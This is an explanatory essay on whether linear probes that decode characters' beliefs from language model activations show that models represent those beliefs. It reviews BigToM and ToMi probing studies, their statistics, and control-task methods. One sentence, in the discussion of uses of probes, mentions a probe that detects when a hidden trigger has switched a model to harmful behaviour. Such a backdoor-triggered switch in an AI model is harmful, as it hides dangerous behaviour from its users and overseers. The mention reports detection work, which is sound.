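# Does Decoding Beliefs from a Language Model's Activations Show That It Represents Them?

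## Probes, false-belief stories and the inference in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It produces a very large number of intermediate results along the way. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of the text from these results. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) applied the method to belief and found that a probe could often classify correctly, from the intermediate results of a fairly small model, whether a statement matched what the main character of a short story believed. The conclusion that the model represents the character's belief rests on several assumptions that a probe's accuracy does not test.

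### The false-belief task

The stories come from developmental psychology. In the best-known version, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must then say where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "the basket", the child has to keep track of what Sally missed instead of going by where the marble is, and most children under four do not. Psychologists call the ability to ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind. Success on the task standardly counts as evidence of this ability, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. Some psychologists, however, have long objected that the test measures it poorly.

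Language models now pass such tests, and Sahin and colleagues give two reasons why this leaves the method behind the answers unclear. False-belief stories are common in the text on which companies train the models, so a model may have memorised the stories or their usual plot. And performance can collapse when the story changes a little. Sclar and colleagues generated stories with varied comings, goings and conversations and then searched for the hardest ones. On those, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, answered 9% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. (Adults also fail some altered versions, so the collapse does not by itself separate models from people.)

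In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of evidence about a model's cognition. Researchers get behavioural evidence by scoring the model's answers, representational evidence by testing what information they can decode from its internal activity, and mechanistic evidence by changing that activity and checking whether the answers change. Probes provide representational evidence, and much of the disagreement about them is over how far such evidence can support a claim that seems to need mechanistic evidence.

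### What a probe measures

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's vector receives information from earlier tokens but not later ones, then passes separately through a small neural network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in", where the vector for "in" can take in information from "New" and "Orleans". The model computes its prediction, which should be "Louisiana", from the last token's vector alone, so all the relevant information has to reach that vector.

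Activations are the numbers that the model computes along the way. Two kinds matter here. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it as a sum, which in simplified notation is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

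where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what the layer's attention heads add and m_ℓ is what its small network adds. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and each layer has many of them working side by side. Because layers add to the stream and do not replace it, something that an early layer wrote can persist through many later ones, whether or not any of them has a use for it.

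Zhu and colleagues studied the outputs of attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story, and each combination of story and statement gets two labels. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle label records whether it is true according to a reader who knows all the facts.

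| Version of the story | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | false | true |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | true | false |

The two labels agree when Noor sees the swap and disagree when she misses it. A classifier that had learned the oracle label instead would therefore get the protagonist label right in two of the four cases, which is chance. Detecting the words "does not see" wouldn't help on its own either, because in that version one statement is true for Noor and the other is false.

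For each head, Zhu and colleagues took the activations at the final token of the statement and trained a linear probe on them:

ŷ = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations from one head, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. To compute w·x, we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the label is "true". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

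Training means adjusting w and b on labelled examples so as to make the loss small:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where y is the correct label (1 or 0) and N the number of examples. The loss is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The language model itself does not change during any of this. Researchers then measure accuracy on held-out data, examples that played no part in the training, because a probe with enough weights can fit the examples it was trained on by memorising them. When a probe beats chance on held-out examples, the property is decodable from the activations.

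The probe receives only the model's activations, not the story. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person thinks a claim is true. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows a weakness in the procedure, because a scan can reveal what someone believes through a pattern that plays no part in the believing. A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that an unsuccessful probe is poor evidence that the information is missing, since the model may hold it in a form that this kind of probe cannot detect.

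### Present, represented, understood

Discussions of these results often treat three claims as one. The weakest is that the activations contain information about the character's belief, meaning only that they vary with the belief in a way that a classifier can exploit. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard examples of information in this sense: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the text of the story also carries information about Noor's belief, which any reader or a sufficiently elaborate classifier could work out from it. A linear probe's success is interesting because such a simple classifier can decode the belief from the activations of a single head.

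A stronger claim is that the model represents the belief, so that some internal state stands for what Noor thinks. How much this adds depends on one's theory of representation. If a state represents something just by carrying information about it, perhaps with a condition on how it came to do so, a good probe provides most of the evidence needed. Other accounts also require that the system use the state. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the general difficulty with probing is that it relies on activity that correlates with states of the world upstream, whereas use depends on the role that activity plays downstream.

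The claim that the model has theory of mind is stronger still. It concerns a general capacity that covers desires and intentions as well as beliefs, and that should show in how the model behaves. A model could represent where Sally thinks the marble is and still have little of this capacity. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such a gap between literal theory of mind, predicting in words what someone thinks, and functional theory of mind, behaving in line with that prediction. A probe trained on one family of stories provides very little evidence about functional theory of mind.

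### Whose belief?

Zhu and colleagues wrote of representations of "self and others' beliefs". They took the probe for the protagonist label to show how the model registers Noor's belief, and the probe for the oracle label to show the model's own. The second reading needs an extra premise, because the oracle label records what is true in a story. Tracking what is true in a story is not the same as believing it, just as a reader of a detective novel can know which character was murdered without believing that a real person has died.

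Whether a language model has beliefs of its own is a separate question. Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model internally tags sentences as true or false and uses those tags to determine its output, and they propose four criteria for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Attributing a belief to someone else is different because the attribution can be correct when the belief is false. Noor may think the pitcher holds oat milk when it holds almond milk, and the false-belief task depends on such cases.

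Researchers can study attributed belief without settling whether the model itself has beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models complete a sentence about what Anna thinks with "blue" and a sentence about the facts with "red". Steele and colleagues investigate how the computation keeps the two apart, and explicitly take no position on when an internal state counts as a belief. Studying attributed belief first seems right, because nothing in the statement "The model represents that Anna believes the cup is blue" implies that the model has beliefs of its own.

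### The inference in five steps

With the claims separated, the route from "a probe can read the belief" to "the model represents the belief" looks like this:

1. A probe predicts the protagonist label on new stories.
2. The model's processing, and not the probe, produced the information that the probe reads.
3. The information concerns the character's belief, and not a cue that happens to go along with it.
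4. The model uses the information.
5. The content of what it uses is an agent's belief, and not something more general.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A probe that does well on new stories may have combined simpler facts in the activations into an answer that the model never computed. Barez and colleagues say that such a property is computable from the activations but not encoded in them in any meaningful sense. The risk is greater with more powerful probes, which is one reason researchers prefer linear ones.

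Even if the model did produce the information, it may be information about something other than belief. Suppose the colour that matches the character's belief always comes last in the stories. The model then needs only to register which colour came last, and a probe that reads this off will score perfectly on belief. Steele and colleagues randomised the order of their clauses for a closely related reason. Otherwise, a model that merely repeats the latest colour could appear to track what Anna thinks. Testing on held-out stories won't reveal the problem if they share the pattern.

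The activations may also contain information about the belief that the model never uses. Models compute a lot that later layers ignore, and Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing as an example. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to remove it, change it, or copy it in from another story, and see whether the model's answers change accordingly. These interventions also bear on the earlier steps. If moving the activations along a probe's direction reliably changes the model's answers about Noor, and moving them along random directions does not, it is harder to hold that the pattern existed only in the probe. It is still possible, because a crude intervention can disturb several things at once.

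A model might also use the decoded information even though it is not specifically about belief. Sahin and colleagues argue for something close to this. In the models they studied, attention heads that respond when a character's belief does not match the facts respond in much the same way to an outdated photograph and to a program variable that keeps its old value. If they are right, part of what looks like a representation of belief is a representation of mismatch in general, although they leave room for further processing that is specific to belief.

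How many steps a person needs depends on what the probe is for. Someone who only wants a detector can stop at step 1, if the cases they care about resemble the ones they tested it on. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues that detects when a hidden trigger has switched a model to harmful behaviour. It scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance, and it can detect the switch whether or not the model uses the pattern that the probe reads. Someone with an informational theory of representation might be satisfied with steps 1 to 3. Anyone who thinks that a pattern is a representation only if the model uses it also needs step 4. On either theory, the specific claim that the model represents a belief needs step 5.

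Zhu and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the decoding results indicate "the existence of internal representations" of beliefs. Taken alone, that sentence goes straight from step 1 to the conclusion. The paper itself is more careful. After reporting the probes, they wrote that it "remains unclear if these representations contribute to the overall social reasoning process", and they went on to test use by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Some of the directions taken from their probes changed the model's answers to false-belief questions. But they had already called the decodable patterns representations before running that test, so they seem to mean little more by the word than decodable information, and part of the dispute is about what the word means. Van Duijn and colleagues credit them with evidence at both the representational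 and the mechanistic level. They also rate the evidence on theory of mind as sparse at both levels, and the steering experiment is the only example of mechanistic evidence in their overview.

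## What belief probes have read out of language models

Zhu and colleagues took the story of Noor from BigToM, a collection that Gandhi and colleagues produced by having GPT-4 fill in 200 templates. The stories share nearly the same plot, in which a character sees a situation, an event changes it, and the character either notices the change or doesn't. In one story, Ravi the farmer finds a branch full of ripe mangoes, and a monkey eats them all while he gathers his tools. In another, fresh flowers in a vase wilt overnight in Aiko's shop. Most of the numbers below come from stories with this plot.

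### One probe for every attention head

Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Zhu and colleagues trained two probes for every head, one for each label. The prompt contained only the story and the statement, with no question about what Noor believed. The researchers did the same with DeepSeek-7B and found a similar pattern.

Probes could decode the oracle label accurately from many attention heads. These heads were in most of the model's layers, apart from the first few, and the best were in the middle. The protagonist label was much harder to decode. Probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. That figure slightly overstates the accuracy. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data into training and validation sets, and the best head averaged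 78.3%.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Best head | Average accuracy | When the character notices | When the character misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle label | 50% | in layer 14 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Protagonist label | 50% | in layer 10 | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both labels at once | 25% | in layer 12 | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Even the best head gets more than one pair in five wrong on the protagonist label. That accuracy is well above chance, but lower than the phrase "the belief can be decoded" suggests.

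The probe still did much better than the model's own answers. When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B what the characters believed and offered two options, it chose correctly in 95% of cases where the character had noticed the change but in only 33% where the character had missed it. A probe on a single head got 76% of the missed cases right. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the answers do not reflect, which makes it less obvious that the model uses that information.

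### Why the protagonist label is hard to read

The protagonist label depends on which milk the statement names and on whether Noor saw the swap, and neither fact settles it alone. Suppose that a head registered the two facts separately, so that the activations for each pair were simply a part for the version of the story plus a part for the statement. Let z be the probe's total, w·x + b, which has to be positive for "true" and negative for "false". Then, whatever the weights are,

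z(sees, almond) + z(misses, oat) = z(sees, oat) + z(misses, almond)

because both sides add up the same parts. To get the protagonist label right, the probe would need both totals on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. At most, it could get three of the four pairs right. The oracle label causes no such trouble, since the probe only has to give almond milk a positive total and oat milk a negative one, whatever Noor saw.

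A head that reliably yields the protagonist label must therefore carry some information about how the two facts combine. This makes 78% more impressive than it looks and helps explain why so few heads reached it. It also helps explain the baseline in Zhu and colleagues' significance tests, which was 75%, or three pairs out of four, rather than 50%. The ten best heads all beat that baseline narrowly, averaging between 76.5% and 78.3%.

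### Reading both labels at once

Zhu and colleagues also trained a four-way probe, which predicts the two labels together. It uses a separate list of weights to compute a total for each of four classes, then converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. The four Noor pairs each have a different combination of labels, so each belongs to a different class.

The best head reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues concluded that individual heads can encode the two perspectives jointly, including whether they agree.

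I would be wary of treating this as further evidence about belief.

With four lists of weights, a probe can tell the four pairs apart even if the head encodes the two facts separately, because each pair is a different combination of version and statement. The equation that prevents the two-way probe from succeeding does not rule this out. The probe could therefore succeed even if the activations carried information only about what happened and whether Noor saw it, and none about what she believes.

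The paper's figures fit this explanation. Whenever the four-way probe picks the correct class, it also gets the protagonist label right, so its best head, in layer 12, yields that label at least 79% of the time. But when a two-way probe is trained on the protagonist label alone, the ten best heads are all in layer 10, even though a layer 12 head would have needed only about 76.5% to join them. The four-way probe seems to use something in layer 12 that a two-way probe can't.

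### Choosing the best of 1,024 heads

The best of 1,024 probes will score well partly by luck, and how much luck matters depends on the size of the validation set. BigToM has 200 templates. Zhu and colleagues tested the model's own answers on 100 stories per condition and withheld those stories from the probes. That left about 100 templates with four pairs each, or roughly 400 pairs to divide between training and validation.

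Suppose they held out 100 pairs and every probe was merely guessing. The scores would then scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. If the heads were independent, the luckiest of 1,024 would typically score around 66%. So luck can produce a respectable result from nothing, but it does not plausibly produce 78%, least of all as an average over 100 divisions of the data. The position of the best heads points the same way. Lucky heads should turn up all over the model, and these are all in one layer (although heads in the same layer read the same input, so their luck is partly shared).

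The statistics are still less firm than they look. The 100 divisions reshuffle the same stories, so the narrow confidence interval for the best head, 77.4% to 79.2%, is little guide to how it would do on other kinds of stories. Zhu and colleagues also corrected their significance tests only for the ten heads they tested, which they had picked as the best of 1,024.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with other material are more reassuring. In one version of BigToM the model must predict what the character will do, and in another it must infer a belief from an action. Heads that did well on one version tended to do well on the others, and the probes found similar directions. They also tested ToMi, an older benchmark whose stories read like lists of events. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar while a belt is in the bathtub, Owen moves the belt to an envelope, and the statement to assess is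 "Look for the belt in the bathtub." Probes could again read the oracle label from most heads and the protagonist label from a few in the middle layers. Across Mistral-7B's heads, accuracy on the two benchmarks correlated at 0.86.

This strong correlation makes it unlikely that BigToM's phrasing explains the best heads' success. But it comes from the four-way probes, so it may show only that the same heads encode what happened and who saw it. The directions were also less similar between the benchmarks than between the versions of BigToM.

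### Twelve models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran similar probes on six Pythia models, whose training text is public, and six of Meta's Llama-2 models. They also used BigToM, but probed the residual stream, with one probe per layer. Since even the largest model has only 80 layers, this leaves much less room for picking a probe that scored well by chance.

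Probes decoded the oracle label easily in every model. Accuracy approached 100% within the first layers of most models, and reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia, which has 70 million parameters. These results are suspicious, because the same small model answered only 41% of BigToM's belief questions correctly and probably wasn't following the stories. In BigToM, the statement that matches the facts describes the changed situation, such as wilted flowers, crushed tomatoes or a projector that is off. A probe could do well by detecting this kind of wording, without comparing the statement to the story.

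The protagonist label became decodable only in the intermediate layers. Probe accuracy there differed widely between models, reaching about 60% for Pythia-12B and about 80% for Llama-2-13B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap to training, which used 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 models and 300 billion for Pythia models. That is plausible, but the two families also differ in other ways.

Fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions, also raised probe accuracy substantially. Bortoletto and colleagues report gains of up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B. The 29-point figure is probably the largest gap at any single layer, because their comparison of each Llama-2 model's best layer shows smaller gains of 20.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 11.2 for the 13-billion one and 5.0 for the 70-billion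 one. The fine-tuned 70-billion model did best, at a little over 90%. Accuracy rose with size in both families, but each Llama-2 curve is based on only three models, too few to predict much about larger ones.

In the paper, the protagonist probes scored well below chance in the early layers, and some of the smaller Pythia models stayed below chance even at their best layer. Bortoletto and colleagues found the same thing when they reproduced the Mistral-7B experiment, and they report that Zhu and colleagues' code replaced every score below 50% with 50%. Some of the heads that appeared to be at chance may therefore have been below it.

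Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the probes fit accidental features of the training examples within a few rounds of training. But a probe that has learned only accidental features should score near 50% on new examples, not far below. The equation for the four totals suggests how it could do worse. If the early layers register version and statement separately, and the probe has fitted three of a story's pairs in training, the equation gives the fourth the wrong sign. For example, if z(sees, almond) is positive and both totals on the right are negative, z(misses, oat) has to be negative, although the correct label is "true". This would happen whenever pairs from one story were split between the training and test data. If this explanation is right, scores below chance show that the early layers have not yet combined the two facts, and the rise in the middle layers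 is better evidence that something there combines them.

Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more weights to adjust. Bortoletto and colleagues checked for this with permuted labels, and their probes performed at chance on them.

### Rewording the prompt

If a model has a stable representation of what Noor believes, small changes to the surrounding text should not matter much. Bortoletto and colleagues tested four such changes. They published the protagonist results as curves over the layers, without numerical values, so only the direction of each effect is clear.

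| Variation | What changes | Accuracy on the protagonist label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens stand before the statement | Generally lower |
| Misleading | A statement from an unrelated story accompanies the relevant one | Lower in every model |
| Time specification | The statement begins "In the end" | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | The story says outright that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, before the swap | Higher |

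Accuracy on the oracle label barely changed. The misleading statement lowered it the most, to around 95%. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the omniscient view robustly, but that their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

The time specification is the most telling case. Adding "In the end" should have helped, because a statement about the pitcher can be true of Noor's belief at the start of the story and false of her belief at the end. It did not help, which suggests that the probes depend more on the form of the text than we would expect if they were reading a representation of Noor's final belief. The gain from stating her initial belief is easier to understand. The added sentence leaves the model with one less inference to make, though it does not give away the answer, since that belief is out of date once Noor sees the swap.

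The misleading prompt is weaker evidence than it appears. In the example that Bortoletto and colleagues print, "The water valve is closed" follows the statement about Noor, so the last token, which the probe reads, belongs to the sentence about the valve. A drop in accuracy could mean that the information about Noor is missing, but it could equally mean that the information is still present at the end of the earlier sentence, which the probe does not read.

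The wording of the statement also matters. In that example it reads "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", whereas Zhu and colleagues use "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The protagonist label records whether the whole sentence is true when the sentence includes "Noor believes". Without those words, the label concerns a point of view that the statement never mentions, so decoding it would be more surprising. Another illustration in the same paper as the "Noor believes" example uses the bare wording, so comparing the two studies' accuracies closely is risky.

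### A grid world on video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended the experiment to models that take video as well as text. They built 1,296 short videos, each with a matching description, in which two agents move around a small grid with three rooms. In the false-belief versions, a closed door keeps an agent from seeing what happens on the other side, while in the true-belief versions the door stays open.

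Li and colleagues trained one probe per attention head in LLaVA-Next-Video-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In LLaVA, probes on many heads from the middle layers to the last predicted the protagonist label accurately. These heads were spread across far more of the model than in Mistral-7B, which Li and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the grid world. Here too, the models' own answers were much less accurate than the probes. LLaVA answered both versions of a story correctly in 0.8% of cases and Qwen in 23.6%, compared with 99.8% for human participants.

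The experiment supports the earlier results less than it might seem to. Li and colleagues labeled their examples differently, counting one as true only if it combined the right viewpoint with the right conclusion about the belief, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting the wrong viewpoint. They also had only 148 samples for the probes and kept 37 of them for validation. By the same calculation as before, if each sample counted once, the luckiest of about a thousand guessing probes would score around 76%.

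### The age and size of the models

The best-known results come from small models of 2023 and 2024. Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B have seven billion parameters each, and the largest model that Bortoletto and colleagues compared, Llama-2-70B, dates from 2023. The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the experiment on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and calls them "relatively small".

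Some newer work intervenes on the activations instead of probing them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces how a model links characters, objects and states in stories where two people may not see each other's actions. Sahin and colleagues studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B, with some analyses of Gemma-2-27B. These models are newer than Mistral-7B and two to four times its size, but far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Outside researchers can't probe the strongest of those systems, because a probe needs the activations and the companies don't release the weights. They could run Zhu and colleagues' experiment on the best open models, and the rise in accuracy from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B gives some reason to expect a higher score.

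## Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe's 78% accuracy on the protagonist label does not show how much of the belief's computation happened in the model and how much in the probe. The activations may only have encoded the text of the story, and the probe may have computed the belief from that.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains why a probe's accuracy alone can't show whether the probe learned the task itself. If the text could in principle be fully recovered from the activations, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe that was itself a large language model could reconstruct Noor's story and answer the question, and we would learn nothing about Mistral-7B. Barez and colleagues report an extreme version of the problem, which Sutter and colleagues demonstrated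 in 2025. If researchers allow a complex enough mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm, even a network with random weights can appear to implement that algorithm.

A linear probe is far weaker than that, but it can still learn. The probes that Bortoletto and colleagues trained on Llama-2-70B had up to 16,385 adjustable numbers. Researchers have to measure how much such a probe can learn on its own.

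### Random labels that follow a rule

Hewitt and Liang measured it with parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to predict each word's tag (noun, verb and so on) from a set of 45. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever that word occurred, in both the training and test text. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, every "dog" counted as an adverb.

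Knowledge of grammar is useless here, because the tags are arbitrary. A probe can still do well by identifying each word from its activations and memorising the tag that goes with it, since most words in the test text also occur in the training text. Accuracy on the control task therefore indicates how much the probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang subtract it from accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity:

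selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They compared linear probes with small neural networks, which pass the activations through a hidden layer of intermediate units before classifying them. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
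| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe gives better evidence, although it also memorised enough to get 71% of the arbitrary tags right. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the network much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

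The large network also often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, which the linear probe did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them. A belief probe poses the same danger, because it could get the protagonist label right by combining what Noor saw with what the statement says. The equation for the four totals greatly limits a linear probe's ability to do this.

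Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Earlier studies had found that probes predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, but the control task reversed the order:

| Source of the activations | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
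| ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Their explanation is that the first layer is closer to the words themselves, so a probe can more easily identify the word there and guess its usual tag. The word is harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% there must rely more on what ELMo computed from the context. The correction matters because, by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer barely beats layers with random weights (top row), which could suggest that training contributed almost nothing.

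### Is there a difference to measure?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole distinction between reading a property and learning the task. In their view, a probe should estimate the mutual information between the activations R and the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before we see the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No one can compute their difference, I(T; R), directly, but a probe's loss gives a lower bound on it, and a probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question a "false dichotomy".

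They then conclude that the activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the text does, which is awkward for everyone who uses probes, including them. The activations can't hold more, because processing can lose information about a label but never add any (the data-processing inequality). They also can't hold less if no two texts produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers.

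In Noor's case, the protagonist label is true half the time, so H(T) is one bit. The text fully determines the label, so the activations at the last token should carry the full bit in every layer above the first few operations, both in Mistral-7B and in a network with random weights. The argument seems correct, and it shows that mutual information is the wrong quantity for the question about belief. The dispute is over whether the model has turned the story into a form from which Noor's belief is easy to read, not over whether the story determines that belief. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

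One such definition comes from *A theory of usable information under computational constraints*, a work that *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) cites. We first fix a family V of probes, such as all linear ones, and count only the information that some member of the family can exploit:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any probe in V can reach with the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without them. Unlike mutual information, the difference between the two can grow as a network processes its input.

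The protagonist label illustrates this. Suppose again that a head separately encodes whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement names. A linear probe can then get three of a story's four pairs right, but the equation forces it to be wrong about the fourth by as much as it is right about the other three combined. Its average loss is always at least one bit, the same as answering "50%" every time. The linearly usable information is therefore zero, although the mutual information is one bit. If a later layer combines the two facts, the usable information can rise to a full bit. We should mean this rise when we say that the model computed the label itself.

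### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure ease of extraction by how few bits it takes to send the labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. That is 0.15 bits when the probability is 90%, 1 bit when it is 50%, and 3.3 bits when it is 10%.

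Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, however, so the cost has to include the learning. In the version called online coding, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any predictions. Both of them train a probe on it and use that probe to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

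Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The total is shorter if the probe learns the rule from a few examples than if it has to memorise the data. The method is still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same sequential scheme.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a powerful probe, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

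| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

In layer 1, the probe's accuracy on real tags is within 6 points of its accuracy on arbitrary tags, but the arbitrary tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, yet the real tags have a much shorter description length. Description length is therefore a considerable improvement on accuracy, and researchers don't have to search for a probe of the right size before using it.

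The best layer still depends on the measure, though. The code for the real tags is shortest at layer 1, while selectivity is highest at layer 2. Code length reflects how easily a probe learns the real tags, and selectivity reflects how much better it does on them than on arbitrary ones.

### What the control score depends on

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control on two copies of GPT-2, one trained and one with all its weights randomly reset. A linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained copy and 35.8% on the reset one, and a network probe's was 69.6% and 45.7%. If the score depended only on the probe, resetting the model should have made no difference.

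Control accuracy therefore reflects both how well the probe memorises and how easily it can identify words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang partly acknowledged this. They explained the difference between ELMo's layers by the availability of word identity, and they compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill. Selectivity is still a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but using it to compare layers or models is riskier, because a layer can score higher just because its activations hold less information about word identity.

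The two untrained baselines also gave opposite results. Arbitrary tags were easier to learn from ELMo's untrained layers than from its trained ones, but harder to learn from the reset GPT-2 than from the trained one. A likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, whereas Li, Cotterell and Sachan randomised all of GPT-2. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also trained their probes for only one pass through the data, which may have been too short for random activations. Anyone who reports an "untrained network" as a baseline should specify which parts were untrained.

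### Permuted labels

Bortoletto and colleagues ran a control that they say follows Hewitt and Liang. They randomly permuted the protagonist labels, then trained and evaluated probes on the permuted data. The probes scored at chance on every model. Bortoletto and colleagues concluded that even probes with many weights cannot learn random labels, and that the higher accuracies of larger models therefore come from the models rather than the size of the probes.

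The result does not support that conclusion. After a random permutation, the label of a held-out pair has no connection to its text or to the labels of the training pairs. Suppose that a probe answers "true" on such a pair with probability q. Half the labels are true, so the probability that it answers correctly is

q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

whatever q may be. This is as true of a probe that is itself a large language model as of a linear one. Any probe would have scored at chance, and the score contains no information about how much the probe can learn.

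The argument requires only that Bortoletto and colleagues scored the probes on examples outside the training set. It doesn't matter whether they held out whole stories or split each story's pairs between training and testing, because permuted labels follow no rule in either case. The result suggests that they did score the probes on held-out examples. Llama-2's activation vectors have at least 4,096 entries, far more than the number of story–statement pairs that BigToM's 200 templates supply for this task. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, so it would have scored far above chance on its own training examples.

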